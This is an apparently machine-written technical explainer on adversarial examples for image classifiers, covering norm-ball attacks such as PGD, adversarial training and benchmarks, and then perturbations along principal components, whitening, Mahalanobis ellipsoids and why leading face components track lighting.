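# Perturbing classifier inputs along semantic feature directions instead of within pixel norm balls

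## Adversarial examples and the pixel norm ball

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A small, deliberately chosen change to the image can make an otherwise accurate classifier return a wrong label, and researchers have written thousands of papers about this since 2013. Their usual test lets every pixel change independently by a small amount. An alternative is to move the whole image along a direction learned from data. Such a direction sometimes matches something a person can name, such as how brightly the background is lit. Much of the alternative's vocabulary and many of its methods come from the pixel-based test, which remains the standard way to compare classifiers.

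### Images, classifiers and adversarial examples

A computer stores a color image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and in an ordinary 8-bit file each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and one can treat it as a point, or vector, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. CIFAR-10, the dataset used for most of the figures below, contains images of this size in ten classes of animals and vehicles.

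A classifier takes an image x as such a vector, computes one score per class, and returns the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. For an image x, this is the shortest vector r such that x + r gets that label and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. They found hard-to-see changes that worked on every sample and every network they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly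 a sixteenth as strong left none. Networks also misclassified many adversarial examples made for other networks with different settings or different training data.

The term "adversarial example" has two current meanings. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the original one, in which the altered input must be very close to a real input. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a broader definition that includes any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however large the change. Under this definition, a plainly visible change of lighting can also produce an adversarial example.

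### Measuring a change

Let δ (delta) be the list of differences between the altered image and the original. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

- The L_2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- The L_infinity norm is the largest single difference, ignoring sign.

An L_p norm ball around an image x contains every image whose difference from x has an L_p norm of at most a budget, ε (epsilon). For example, if x has only three values and they change by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the change has an L_2 norm of 0.05 and an L_infinity norm of 0.04. With a budget of 0.04, the altered image is inside the L_infinity ball but outside the L_2 ball. In three dimensions, the L_2 ball is a solid sphere and the L_infinity ball is a cube.

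For CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 8/255 in L_infinity and 0.5 in L_2. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) followed earlier papers in using these values for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and chose 4/255 in L_infinity for the larger ImageNet photographs. A budget of 8/255 lets each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by the full amount gives an L_2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the L_2 budget. The L_2 budget, however, allows a single value to change by half its range, which the L_infinity budget forbids. Neither ball contains the other, so a result for one does not necessarily hold for the other.

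A threat model is the set of changes a classifier must withstand, together with what the attacker knows. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the classifier completely and succeeds by causing any wrong label. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines a black-box attacker as one who can observe only the classifier's inputs and outputs. A targeted attacker needs one particular wrong label. Goodfellow justifies the severe white-box assumption by arguing that if the attacker has to commit first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, whereas a defender who commits first faces an attacker who can adapt.

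### Searching the ball

The attacker wants the change inside the ball that does the most harm:

maximize L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and ‖δ‖ is the chosen norm.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to explain why a small budget ε can be enough to change a prediction. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker increases this sum the most by moving every value by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. The sum then grows by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. For fixed ε and m, the increase is proportional to n. For a 32 by 32 color image and a budget of 8/255, ε × n is about 96, so the attack shifts the sum as much as moving 96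 values of average weight from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over short distances. Their fast gradient sign method computes how fast the loss rises with each pixel value (the gradient) and moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, with ε set to 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

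Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by a small amount, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball. For L_infinity this means cutting any difference larger than ε down to ε.
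5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Steps 2 to 4 compute xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient and Π is the projection.

PGD can stop at a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one. To examine this, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. The researchers concluded that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

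### Adversarial training and certificates

The same maximization gives a method of defense. For each batch of training images, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two levels, in which training minimizes over the weights the average of the highest loss that the attacker can reach:

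minimize over weights: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. A similar network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. When they trained networks with the weaker one-step method at the same budget, the networks resisted that method but had no resistance to PGD.

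Researchers summarize such results as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. An attack can miss a change that causes an error, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. This bound has often been loose. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later attacks defeated more than 50 defenses published at leading conferences.

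RobustBench applies one fixed test, AutoAttack, to every entry. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one works without gradients. The leaderboard also excludes some kinds of classifier, such as randomized ones, because they can make gradient attacks fail without being more robust. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

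A robustness certificate is a proof that the classifier returns the same label for every input in a stated set, such as a norm ball around one image. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that a certificate does not depend on any particular attack, so it also rules out undiscovered attacks within the same threat model. Finding the largest ball for which the label holds is computationally intractable for deep networks, so practical methods certify a smaller one. The share of test images with a correct and certified label is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, often far below the true value.

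### Why the norm ball became standard

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy based their L_infinity budget on the precision of images. An 8-bit file discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not change its output when every pixel changes by less than that. Researchers soon used larger budgets, which they justified by the ease of labeling instead. A test needs correct labels, and paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. If the ball is small enough, an experimenter can give every image in it the label of the original.

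Goodfellow later called the resulting setup a "toy game" and compared it to the fruit fly in biology. It was meant for basic research, and a solution was supposed to carry over to harder problems. It is also convenient, because one norm and one number define the whole test, the projection in PGD is easy to compute, and laboratories using the same budget can compare their results directly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same "standard rules" in well over fifty papers on defenses, although they doubted that the rules matched any real security threat.

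Researchers have disagreed about what the norm ball should represent. Mądry and colleagues wanted a set of changes that captures visual similarity. Goodfellow considers it a misconception that the changes should be imperceptible, and would make ε as large as possible without changing the correct class. Goodfellow's view fits the leaderboard better, since Croce and colleagues relied on budgets "chosen such that the true label should stay the same". It also allows tests that don't use a norm ball, because even a large, visible change qualifies if it preserves the correct label.

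Goodfellow's case for L_infinity over L_2 rests on the same idea. In a comparison of MNIST digits, the closest pair from different classes, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart in L_2. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel left a 4 recognizable but moved it 4.8 in L_2, so an L_2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 could also include a 9. In L_infinity, the noise moved the 4 only 0.3, while the closest pair from different classes were 0.76 apart. L_infinity therefore suits a test that gives each perturbed image its original label, at least for digits, which are nearly black and white.

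### Norm-ball robustness in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table lists the most robust model in each category, with accuracy in percent.

| Images and budget | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L_infinity 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.50 |
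| CIFAR-10, L_2 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L_infinity 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, L_infinity 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 |

All four models use MeanSparse, a 2024 technique that modifies a network after training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different CIFAR-10 model first. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained that model to 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The two models differ by little more than a point. In early 2021 the top score was 66.6%. Progress has since slowed, and the newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. Small networks score much lower. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% on CIFAR-10 for a fast training method, about the same as a slower multi-step method.

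Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 41 of the CIFAR-10 models in the L_infinity category with ordinary networks of the same design, and the robust models were 7.9 points less accurate on average. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider even the "toy" problem of norm-ball robustness largely unsolved.

Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the gap on their own. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and extrapolated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They predicted that reaching this level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. They also showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best network. People scored only about 90% too, because roughly one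 image in ten no longer fitted its original label. The study was small, and attacks on robust networks are known to mislead people more than attacks on ordinary ones. Still, it suggests that a budget of 8/255 is already slightly too large for images of this size, and that a classifier could score 100% only by giving some images labels that people would reject.

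## Moving an input along a principal component

An attacker who may only move an image along a fixed direction chooses one number, the distance, whereas an attacker inside an L_infinity ball chooses 3,072 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image, one per pixel value. The direction comes from data, most simply through principal component analysis (PCA). *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes PCA as creating new uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance. For images, the original variables are the pixel values, and each new variable measures how far an image lies along one direction in pixel space.

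### Finding the components

Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, explains PCA with the example of three cameras filming a ball on a spring. Each camera records two coordinates, so every moment yields six numbers, although the ball only moves back and forth along a line. PCA recovers that line as the direction in which the recordings vary most. Images are redundant in a similar way, because many pixels tend to brighten and darken together.

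For a set of images with d pixel values each, the procedure is:

1. Average the images, pixel by pixel, to get the mean image μ.
2. Subtract μ from every image.
3. For each pair of pixels, multiply their two deviations from the mean and average the products over all images. The results form the covariance matrix S, with d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each pixel, and a large positive entry elsewhere means that two pixels rise and fall together.
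4. Find the eigenvectors of S, the unit-length vectors v that keep their direction when multiplied by S, so that Sv = λv. Sort them by λ, largest first.

The eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are the principal components, all at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the data along vₖ. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 principal components, and each is a list of 3,072 numbers that can be displayed as a picture.

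*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) shows why the direction of greatest variance must be an eigenvector. The variance of the data along any unit vector u is uᵀSu, which equals λ₁(u·v₁)² + λ₂(u·v₂)² + … The squared terms add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It reaches its maximum, λ₁, when u points along v₁. Repeating the argument for directions perpendicular to v₁ gives v₂, and so on.

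An example with four pixels in a row shows the whole calculation. Suppose the images are bright, with a mean of 250 for every pixel on the scale from 0 to 255. Each pixel has a variance of 4.25. The covariance is also 4.25 between pixels 1 and 3 and between pixels 2 and 4, and it is 3.75 for every other pair. Multiplying S by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 4.25 + 3.75 + 4.25 + 3.75 = 16 in every position, so this vector keeps its direction and its eigenvalue is 16. Multiplying S by (1, −1, 1, −1) returns the same vector, with an eigenvalue of 1. Dividing both vectors by 2 gives them unit length:

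- v₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, the overall light, with a standard deviation of √16 = 4
- v₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, a fine pattern, with a standard deviation of 1

The two remaining components have zero variance, because pixels 1 and 3 always have the same value, as do pixels 2 and 4. Zero-variance directions also occur whenever there are fewer images than pixel values.

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so −v₁ is as valid as v₁. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, note that different software often returns different signs. A positive step along the same component may therefore brighten an image in one program and darken it in another, so a test should cover both signs.

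### One number for every pixel

Moving an image x along component k means computing

x′ = x + t vₖ

Only the number t is left to choose. Each pixel changes by t times its entry in vₖ, so doubling t doubles every change. Because vₖ has unit length, the L_2 length of the change is |t|. The mean was needed to find the directions, but it does not appear in the formula because the move starts from the image itself.

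An image's position along a component is its score, vₖ·(x − μ). In the four-pixel example, the image (253, 251, 253, 251) has a score of 4 for light and 2 for pattern. A step of t = 4 along v₁ adds 2 to every pixel, which gives (255, 253, 255, 253) and raises the light score to 8. A step of t = 4 along v₂ gives (255, 249, 255, 249) and raises the pattern score to 6. Each step leaves the other score unchanged because the components are at right angles.

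Any change δ to an image, including one found by PGD, is a sum of moves along principal components. The coefficient for component k is vₖ·δ, and the squared coefficients add up to the squared L_2 length of δ. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) uses these coefficients to calculate what share of an ordinary adversarial perturbation lies along each component. An attack inside a norm ball may move the image along all 3,072 components at once, in any combination.

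The images that a single component can reach form the simplest kind of feature neighborhood. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) defines a feature as a function f that takes an image and an amount and returns a changed image, with f(x, 0) = x. The neighborhood of x is the set of all images f(x, δ) for amounts δ between zero and a limit. The paper's features include brightness, contrast and hue. For a principal component, f(x, t) = x + t vₖ, so the neighborhood is a straight segment, which extends to both sides of x if t may be negative. With several features, f₁ acts on the image first, f₂ on the result, and so on, each with its own limit. The neighborhood then has one dimension per feature, regardless of the number of pixels.

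The pixels in such a neighborhood depend on one another. On the segment along v₁, for example, the change in pixel 1 determines the changes in the other three. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen warn that replacing a feature neighborhood with the smallest pixel-by-pixel box around it produces many false alarms. For steps of up to 4 along v₁, each pixel in that box can change independently by up to 2, so the box also contains the change (+2, −2, +2, −2), which is unrelated to overall light.

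A long step can push pixels out of their valid range. These pixels are usually clipped, so that anything above 255 becomes 255 and anything below 0 becomes 0, but clipping changes the direction of the move. A step of t = 8 along v₁ would turn (253, 251, 253, 251) into (257, 255, 257, 255), which clipping reduces to (255, 255, 255, 255). The actual change is (2, 4, 2, 4), or 6 units along v₁ and −2 along v₂, and the fine pattern has disappeared. To stay on the line, the step would have to stop at t = 4, where the brightest pixels reach 255. This limit differs from image to image, so two images with the same nominal budget may not be able to move equally far.

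### Length or standard deviations

The two steps of t = 4 in the example have the same L_2 length, 4, and the same L_infinity length, 2, so any L_2 or L_infinity ball around the input that contains one also contains the other. But the step along v₁ is one standard deviation of the data in that direction, while the step along v₂ is four. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one image in three lies at least one standard deviation from the mean, and about one in 16,000 lies at least four away.

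An experimenter can state the size of a step as a raw length t or as a number of standard deviations, s = t/√λₖ. Raw length allows comparison with a norm ball of the same radius. Standard deviations relate the step to the variation in real images and suit comparisons between components with very different spreads. The choice matters a great deal when a test covers many components, because one standard deviation is a long step along the leading components and a tiny one along the last. A fixed length that is modest for the first component may go far beyond anything in the data for the last.

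Whitening makes this conversion for all components at once. As Kessy and colleagues define it, whitening is a linear transformation after which the variables are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. PCA whitening first rotates the data, replacing pixel values with scores, and then divides each score by its standard deviation:

zₖ = vₖ·(x − μ) / √λₖ

The image (253, 251, 253, 251) has whitened coordinates (1, 2). The step along v₁ takes it to (2, 2), and the equally long step along v₂ takes it to (1, 6).

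Whitened data remain white under any rotation, so there are infinitely many whitening transformations. One of them, ZCA whitening, rotates the rescaled data back to pixel coordinates. Kessy and colleagues prove that ZCA keeps the whitened data as close as possible to the original data. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) notes that people can still recognize ZCA-whitened images, unlike PCA-whitened ones. The choice of whitening transformation does not affect the measured size of a perturbation, because rotations preserve lengths.

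A component with zero variance cannot be divided by its standard deviation, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies any noise in the component. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* mentions two remedies, adding a small constant to every eigenvalue or keeping only the largest eigenvalues. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, keep the leading components and also raise any eigenvalue below 0.000001 to that value.

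### The Mahalanobis ellipsoid

The length of a change in whitened coordinates is its Mahalanobis distance. If cₖ is the coefficient of the change δ along component k, then

Mahalanobis distance = √(c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + …) = √(δᵀS⁻¹δ)

This becomes the ordinary straight-line distance when the variables are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1 (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*).

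All changes with a Mahalanobis distance of at most r form a ball in whitened coordinates. In pixel space, the same set is an ellipsoid that extends r√λₖ along component k, so the largest allowed change along each component is proportional to the data's standard deviation in that direction. In the four-pixel example with r = 1, the ellipsoid extends 4 units along v₁ and 1 unit along v₂.

This limit applies to all the components combined. A change of 2 units along v₁ and 0.5 along v₂ has a Mahalanobis distance of √(4/16 + 0.25), or about 0.71, and is inside the ellipsoid. A change of 3 and 0.9 has a distance of about 1.17 and is outside, although either change alone would be inside. If each component instead had a separate limit, as in the neighborhoods of Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, the allowed set would be a tilted box containing the ellipsoid. The difference grows with the number of components.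 With 500, the corners of the box have a Mahalanobis distance of r√500, or more than 22 times r.

The ellipsoid allows no movement along directions without variance. Brightening only pixel 1 by 4 units has the same L_2 length as the two steps above, but it breaks the rule that pixels 1 and 3 are equal, so no ellipsoid contains it, however large r is. If an experimenter replaced the zero eigenvalues with 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero, the distance would be about 28, and with 0.000001 it would be about 2,800. The choice of this constant can therefore determine how severely the threat model restricts changes that never occur in the data.

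Erdemir and colleagues built the ellipsoid into adversarial training. They take ordinary PGD steps, and whenever the total change exceeds the limit on Mahalanobis distance, they scale the whole change down to that limit. They worked with tabular data for detecting malware, credit risk and spam, where changing each entry independently can produce an impossible record. In credit applications, for instance, the number of dependents is correlated with age. The ellipsoid allows larger changes along such correlations than against them.

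The ellipsoid is centered on the input, not on the mean of the data, so a small Mahalanobis distance does not guarantee a typical result. For example, the image (253, 251, 253, 251) already has a pattern two standard deviations above the mean, and one more step takes it to three. Erdemir and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data, a smaller Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a higher probability, but they calculate this probability from the change alone, not from the altered input.

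An ellipsoid called "Mahalanobis" can also stretch in different directions, depending on the matrix that defines its norm. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) defines a Mahalanobis norm as √(xᵀMx) for any positive definite matrix M. The ellipsoid is longest in the direction where the data vary most if M is the inverse covariance, but shortest in that direction if M is the covariance itself.

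The gap between the two distances may help explain why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyzes a simplified model with Gaussian data and traces the classifier's vulnerability to a misalignment between the Mahalanobis distance of the data and the L_2 distance that limits the attacker.

### Segments, restricted balls and ellipsoids

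Researchers use similar language for three different sets: a segment along one component, a norm ball restricted to a PCA subspace (all combinations of a chosen group of components), and the ellipsoid. The table compares these sets with an ordinary L_2 ball for the four-pixel example, using limits that allow steps of up to 4 along v₁.

| Set of allowed changes | (+2, +2, +2, +2) | (+2, −2, +2, −2) | (+1.25, +0.75, +1.25, +0.75) | (+4, 0, 0, 0) |
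|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment along v₁, t from −4 to 4 | inside | outside | outside | outside |
| L_2 ball of radius 4, restricted to v₁ and v₂ | inside | inside | inside | outside |
| Ellipsoid with r = 1 | inside | outside | inside | outside |
| Ordinary L_2 ball of radius 4 | inside | inside | inside | inside |

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, restrict the norm ball to the subspace of the leading principal components. They do this to keep changes close to the data manifold, the thin, curved region of pixel space near which real images are assumed to lie. The manifold's exact shape is unknown, so the subspace serves as an approximation. For CIFAR-10, they keep between 500 and 3,000 of the 3,072 components, and for comparison they also run the attack on the same number of lowest-variance components.

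Eigenvalues determine which components belong to the subspace, but not how far an input may move along each one. Xiao and colleagues allow a move of the full ε along every component they keep, so an input can move as far along the 500th as along the first. As they point out, the restricted ball is a subset of the ordinary norm ball. A classifier that withstands every change in the ordinary ball therefore withstands every change in the restricted one. This guarantee does not hold for a segment or an ellipsoid that extends beyond ε.

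The restriction is easy to apply in L_2, where the norm of the coefficients equals the norm of the change in pixel space, so PGD can work directly on the coefficients. In other norms, projecting back onto the allowed set after each step requires solving a separate optimization problem. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) nevertheless combines an L_infinity budget with a subspace of low-variance principal components. For CIFAR-10, the attack may use only the components that remain after the leading ones have accounted for 99% of the variance. This is also a "PCA attack", but it changes images in directions where real images hardly differ.

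Niazi and colleagues combine a subspace with an ellipsoid by keeping a limited number of components and giving each one a budget proportional to its standard deviation. They use the resulting shape for random noise in a statistical robustness guarantee.

### Components from all data, one class or nearby images

The components depend on which images are used to compute the covariance matrix. Using the whole training set gives global components, which are the same directions for every input. *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) notes that the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of a sample are only estimates of the true ones. More images improve these estimates, so global components are also the most stable. But the global covariance mixes the variation within each class with the differences between class averages. If photographs of ships are on average bluer than photographs of frogs, a leading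 component may point partly from frogs toward ships, and a long step along it could change what the image shows.

Class-wise components avoid this by using only images with one label. Xiao and colleagues use the components for the class of the image under attack. This requires the correct label, which an experimenter has but a deployed classifier does not. The components are also computed from less data, since each CIFAR-10 class contains only a tenth of the training images.

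Erdemir and colleagues chose the opposite class in their malware experiments. The attacker wants a malicious file to pass as benign, so they computed the covariance from benign files and compared it with the covariance of all files. Adversarial training with the benign covariance came closest to a defense based on expert knowledge of the attacks, at all but one of the perturbation sizes they tried. They explain that the benign covariance steers the changes toward the class the attacker is imitating. This is an advantage in a security test, but a test that assumes the label stays the same needs a direction that does not lead toward another class.

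Local components come from the images closest to the input. Shlens gives the example of a person riding a Ferris wheel to show where global PCA fails. The angle of the wheel is enough to describe the rider's position, but the path is a circle and PCA only finds straight lines. If the positions are spread evenly, the variance is the same in every direction and the choice of components is arbitrary. PCA on a short arc around the rider finds the tangent to the wheel at that point, which is a useful direction only for short steps. On a wheel with a radius of 50 meters, a 5-meter step along the tangent ends 25 centimeters off the wheel, and a 25-meter step ends almost 6 meters off.

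Niazi and colleagues apply this idea to images. For each input, they find the 500 nearest training images in L_2 distance, subtract their mean, and compute the covariance matrix and its eigenvectors. Their face photographs have about 150,000 pixel values each, but 500 images can yield at most 499 components with nonzero variance. The method treats all other directions as having zero variance, whether or not faces vary along them.

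The number of neighbors involves a trade-off, which Niazi and colleagues express as an error of roughly

√(m/k) + ρ/τ

Here m is the number of dimensions of the manifold, k is the number of neighbors, ρ is the distance to the farthest neighbor, and τ is a length that is small where the manifold bends sharply. Using more neighbors reduces the first term by averaging out chance differences, but increases the second because the neighborhood covers a more strongly curved region. In the paper's tests on faces, 250 to 750 neighbors generally gave more stable results than 128 or 1,000.

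Local components also require L_2 distance to pick out images that are actually similar. Niazi and colleagues consider this more plausible for datasets with a standardized layout, such as their face photographs, than for ordinary photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere in the frame. The directions also vary between inputs. The first local component may alter the mouth in one face and the hair in another, so a result for "the first component" does not refer to the same change throughout the test set. Each global component refers to a single change, but PCA selects it for its variance alone. Shlens calls the assumption that large variance marks important structure strong and sometimes incorrect.

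## When a principal component means something, such as lighting

Although PCA selects components only for their variance, a leading one can still coincide with something a person can name. The usual example is lighting. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A change in lighting changes many pixels together.
2. A change shared by many pixels adds a lot of variance along one direction.
3. PCA puts the direction with the most variance first, so a leading component tends to follow the lighting.

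Lighting can account for more variance than a larger change to fewer pixels, because it affects the whole image. Suppose all 1,024 pixels of a 32 by 32 grayscale portrait brighten and darken together, each with a standard deviation of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The variance along this shared direction is 1,024 × 10², or 102,400. Suppose the sitters also wear hats of various shades, which always cover the same 50 pixels and add a standard deviation of 40 to each. The hats contribute 50 × 40², or 80,000, along their own direction, which is less than lighting contributes even though they change each pixel they cover four times as much.

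Each step depends on the data. Step 1 holds when a cloud passes over the sun, but it may fail for a desk lamp that lights only one corner of a room. Step 2 requires the lighting to vary. If the same studio lamp lit every portrait, lighting would add no variance and the hats would come first. Step 3 requires lighting to change every image in roughly the same pattern. It also requires that no other cause with similar variance overlap with that pattern. Photographs of faces come closest to meeting these conditions.

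### Faces under a moving lamp

Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, described a near-real-time system that recognized people from the principal components of face photographs. Each component looks like a ghostly face when displayed as a picture, so they called it an eigenface. In many of their tests, they computed the components from 16 images, kept seven of the components, and identified a new photograph by comparing its seven scores with those of known people. They cautioned that eigenfaces do not necessarily correspond to features such as eyes, ears and noses.

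Lighting soon caused problems for this method. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, cite an earlier finding that changes in light and viewpoint almost always alter the image of a face more than a change of person does. PCA keeps whatever varies most, so it keeps the variation in lighting. Other researchers had suggested that the first three components mostly capture this variation. If so, ignoring them should improve recognition.

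Belhumeur and colleagues tested this on 330 photographs of five people, who held their heads still while the main light changed direction in steps of 15 degrees. They first gave every image the same average brightness and contrast, so the direction of the light mattered more than its strength. A second test used 160 photographs of 16 people with varying lighting, expressions and glasses. For comparison, they developed "Fisherfaces", directions computed using the people's names to separate different people while suppressing variation among photographs of the same person. The table gives the percentage of faces that each method misidentified.

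| Test | Leading components | Same number, skipping the first three | Fisherfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light 45° off the camera axis, after training with nearly frontal light | 41.5 | 27.7 | 4.6 |
| Light 45° off the camera axis, after training with both nearly frontal and 75° light | 33.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Varied lighting, expressions and glasses, closely cropped faces | 24.4 | 15.3 | 7.3 |

Skipping three components reduced the errors in every row, which suggests that these components carry more information about lighting than about identity. But Belhumeur and colleagues doubt that the first several components correspond to lighting alone, and they warn that discarding them may also discard information about identity. Fisherfaces still made far fewer errors, which suggests that lighting affects later components too.

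Another experiment tested glasses detection on 36 photographs, half of them of people wearing glasses. With the scores on ten principal components, the error rate was 52.6%, no better than chance. A single direction learned from labeled examples reduced it to 5.3%. Glasses are easy to name, but they cover few pixels, and PCA won't necessarily give them a component of their own.

### Why lighting needs so few directions

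Physics explains why a handful of components can hold most of the lighting. A matte, or Lambertian, surface looks equally bright from every viewpoint. If a single distant lamp illuminates it, the brightness of a point is

brightness = a (n · s)

Here a is the albedo, the share of light that the surface reflects. The unit vector n is perpendicular to the surface, and s points toward the lamp, with a length equal to the lamp's strength. Since n · s = n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + n₃s₃, every image of the object from a fixed viewpoint is a sum of the same three images, weighted by the three coordinates of s. PCA on such images would find at most three components with any variance.

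Moving along one of these directions, however, changes more than one property of the lamp. If the lamp is straight ahead, at s = (0, 0, 1), adding the image for sideways light with a weight of 1 produces the image for s = (1, 0, 1), in which the lamp has turned by 45 degrees and become 41% stronger. Turning the lamp without strengthening it would require a curved path through at least two of the three directions.

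The formula also gives a negative brightness wherever the surface faces away from the lamp. Those points are in shadow and get no light from it, so the correct expression is a × max(0, n · s), which breaks the three-image rule. Real lighting can also come from any number of lamps, windows and reflections, so describing it exactly would take infinitely many numbers.

In *Lambertian Reflectance and Linear Subspaces*, Basri and Jacobs (2003) proved that images of a convex matte object under any distant lighting lie close to a nine-dimensional linear subspace. The object must be convex so that no part of it casts a shadow on another. Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan independently derived the underlying formula.

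The proof works because matte reflection blurs the light. Each point on the surface receives light from half of all directions, with light from straight above contributing the most and light from the side the least. A neighboring point that faces a slightly different way receives light from almost the same half, so the shading changes gradually across the object, however intricate the lighting is.

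To make this precise, one writes the lighting as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of waves on a sphere. There is one pattern of order 0, which is constant, three of order 1, five of order 2, and 2l + 1 of order l. Higher orders have finer detail. Matte reflection multiplies each pattern by a factor that depends only on its order:

| Order | Number of patterns | Factor, relative to order 0 |
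|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | −0.04 |

Orders 0 to 2 contain 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 patterns, which together account for about 99% of the energy (squared strength) of the reflection filter.

Ramamoorthi (2002), in *Analytic PCA Construction for Theoretical Analysis of Lighting Variability*, derived the principal components mathematically from these nine patterns, assuming that light is equally likely to come from any direction. A camera sees only the half of the object that faces it. Over this half, the nine patterns are no longer orthogonal and partly duplicate one another, so fewer components are enough. For a human face, the first five components account for 42%, 33%, 16%, 3.5% and 2.1% of the variance, or 97% in total. Earlier measurements on a real face had found 90% for three components and 94% for five, close to Ramamoorthi's predictions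 of 91% and 97%.

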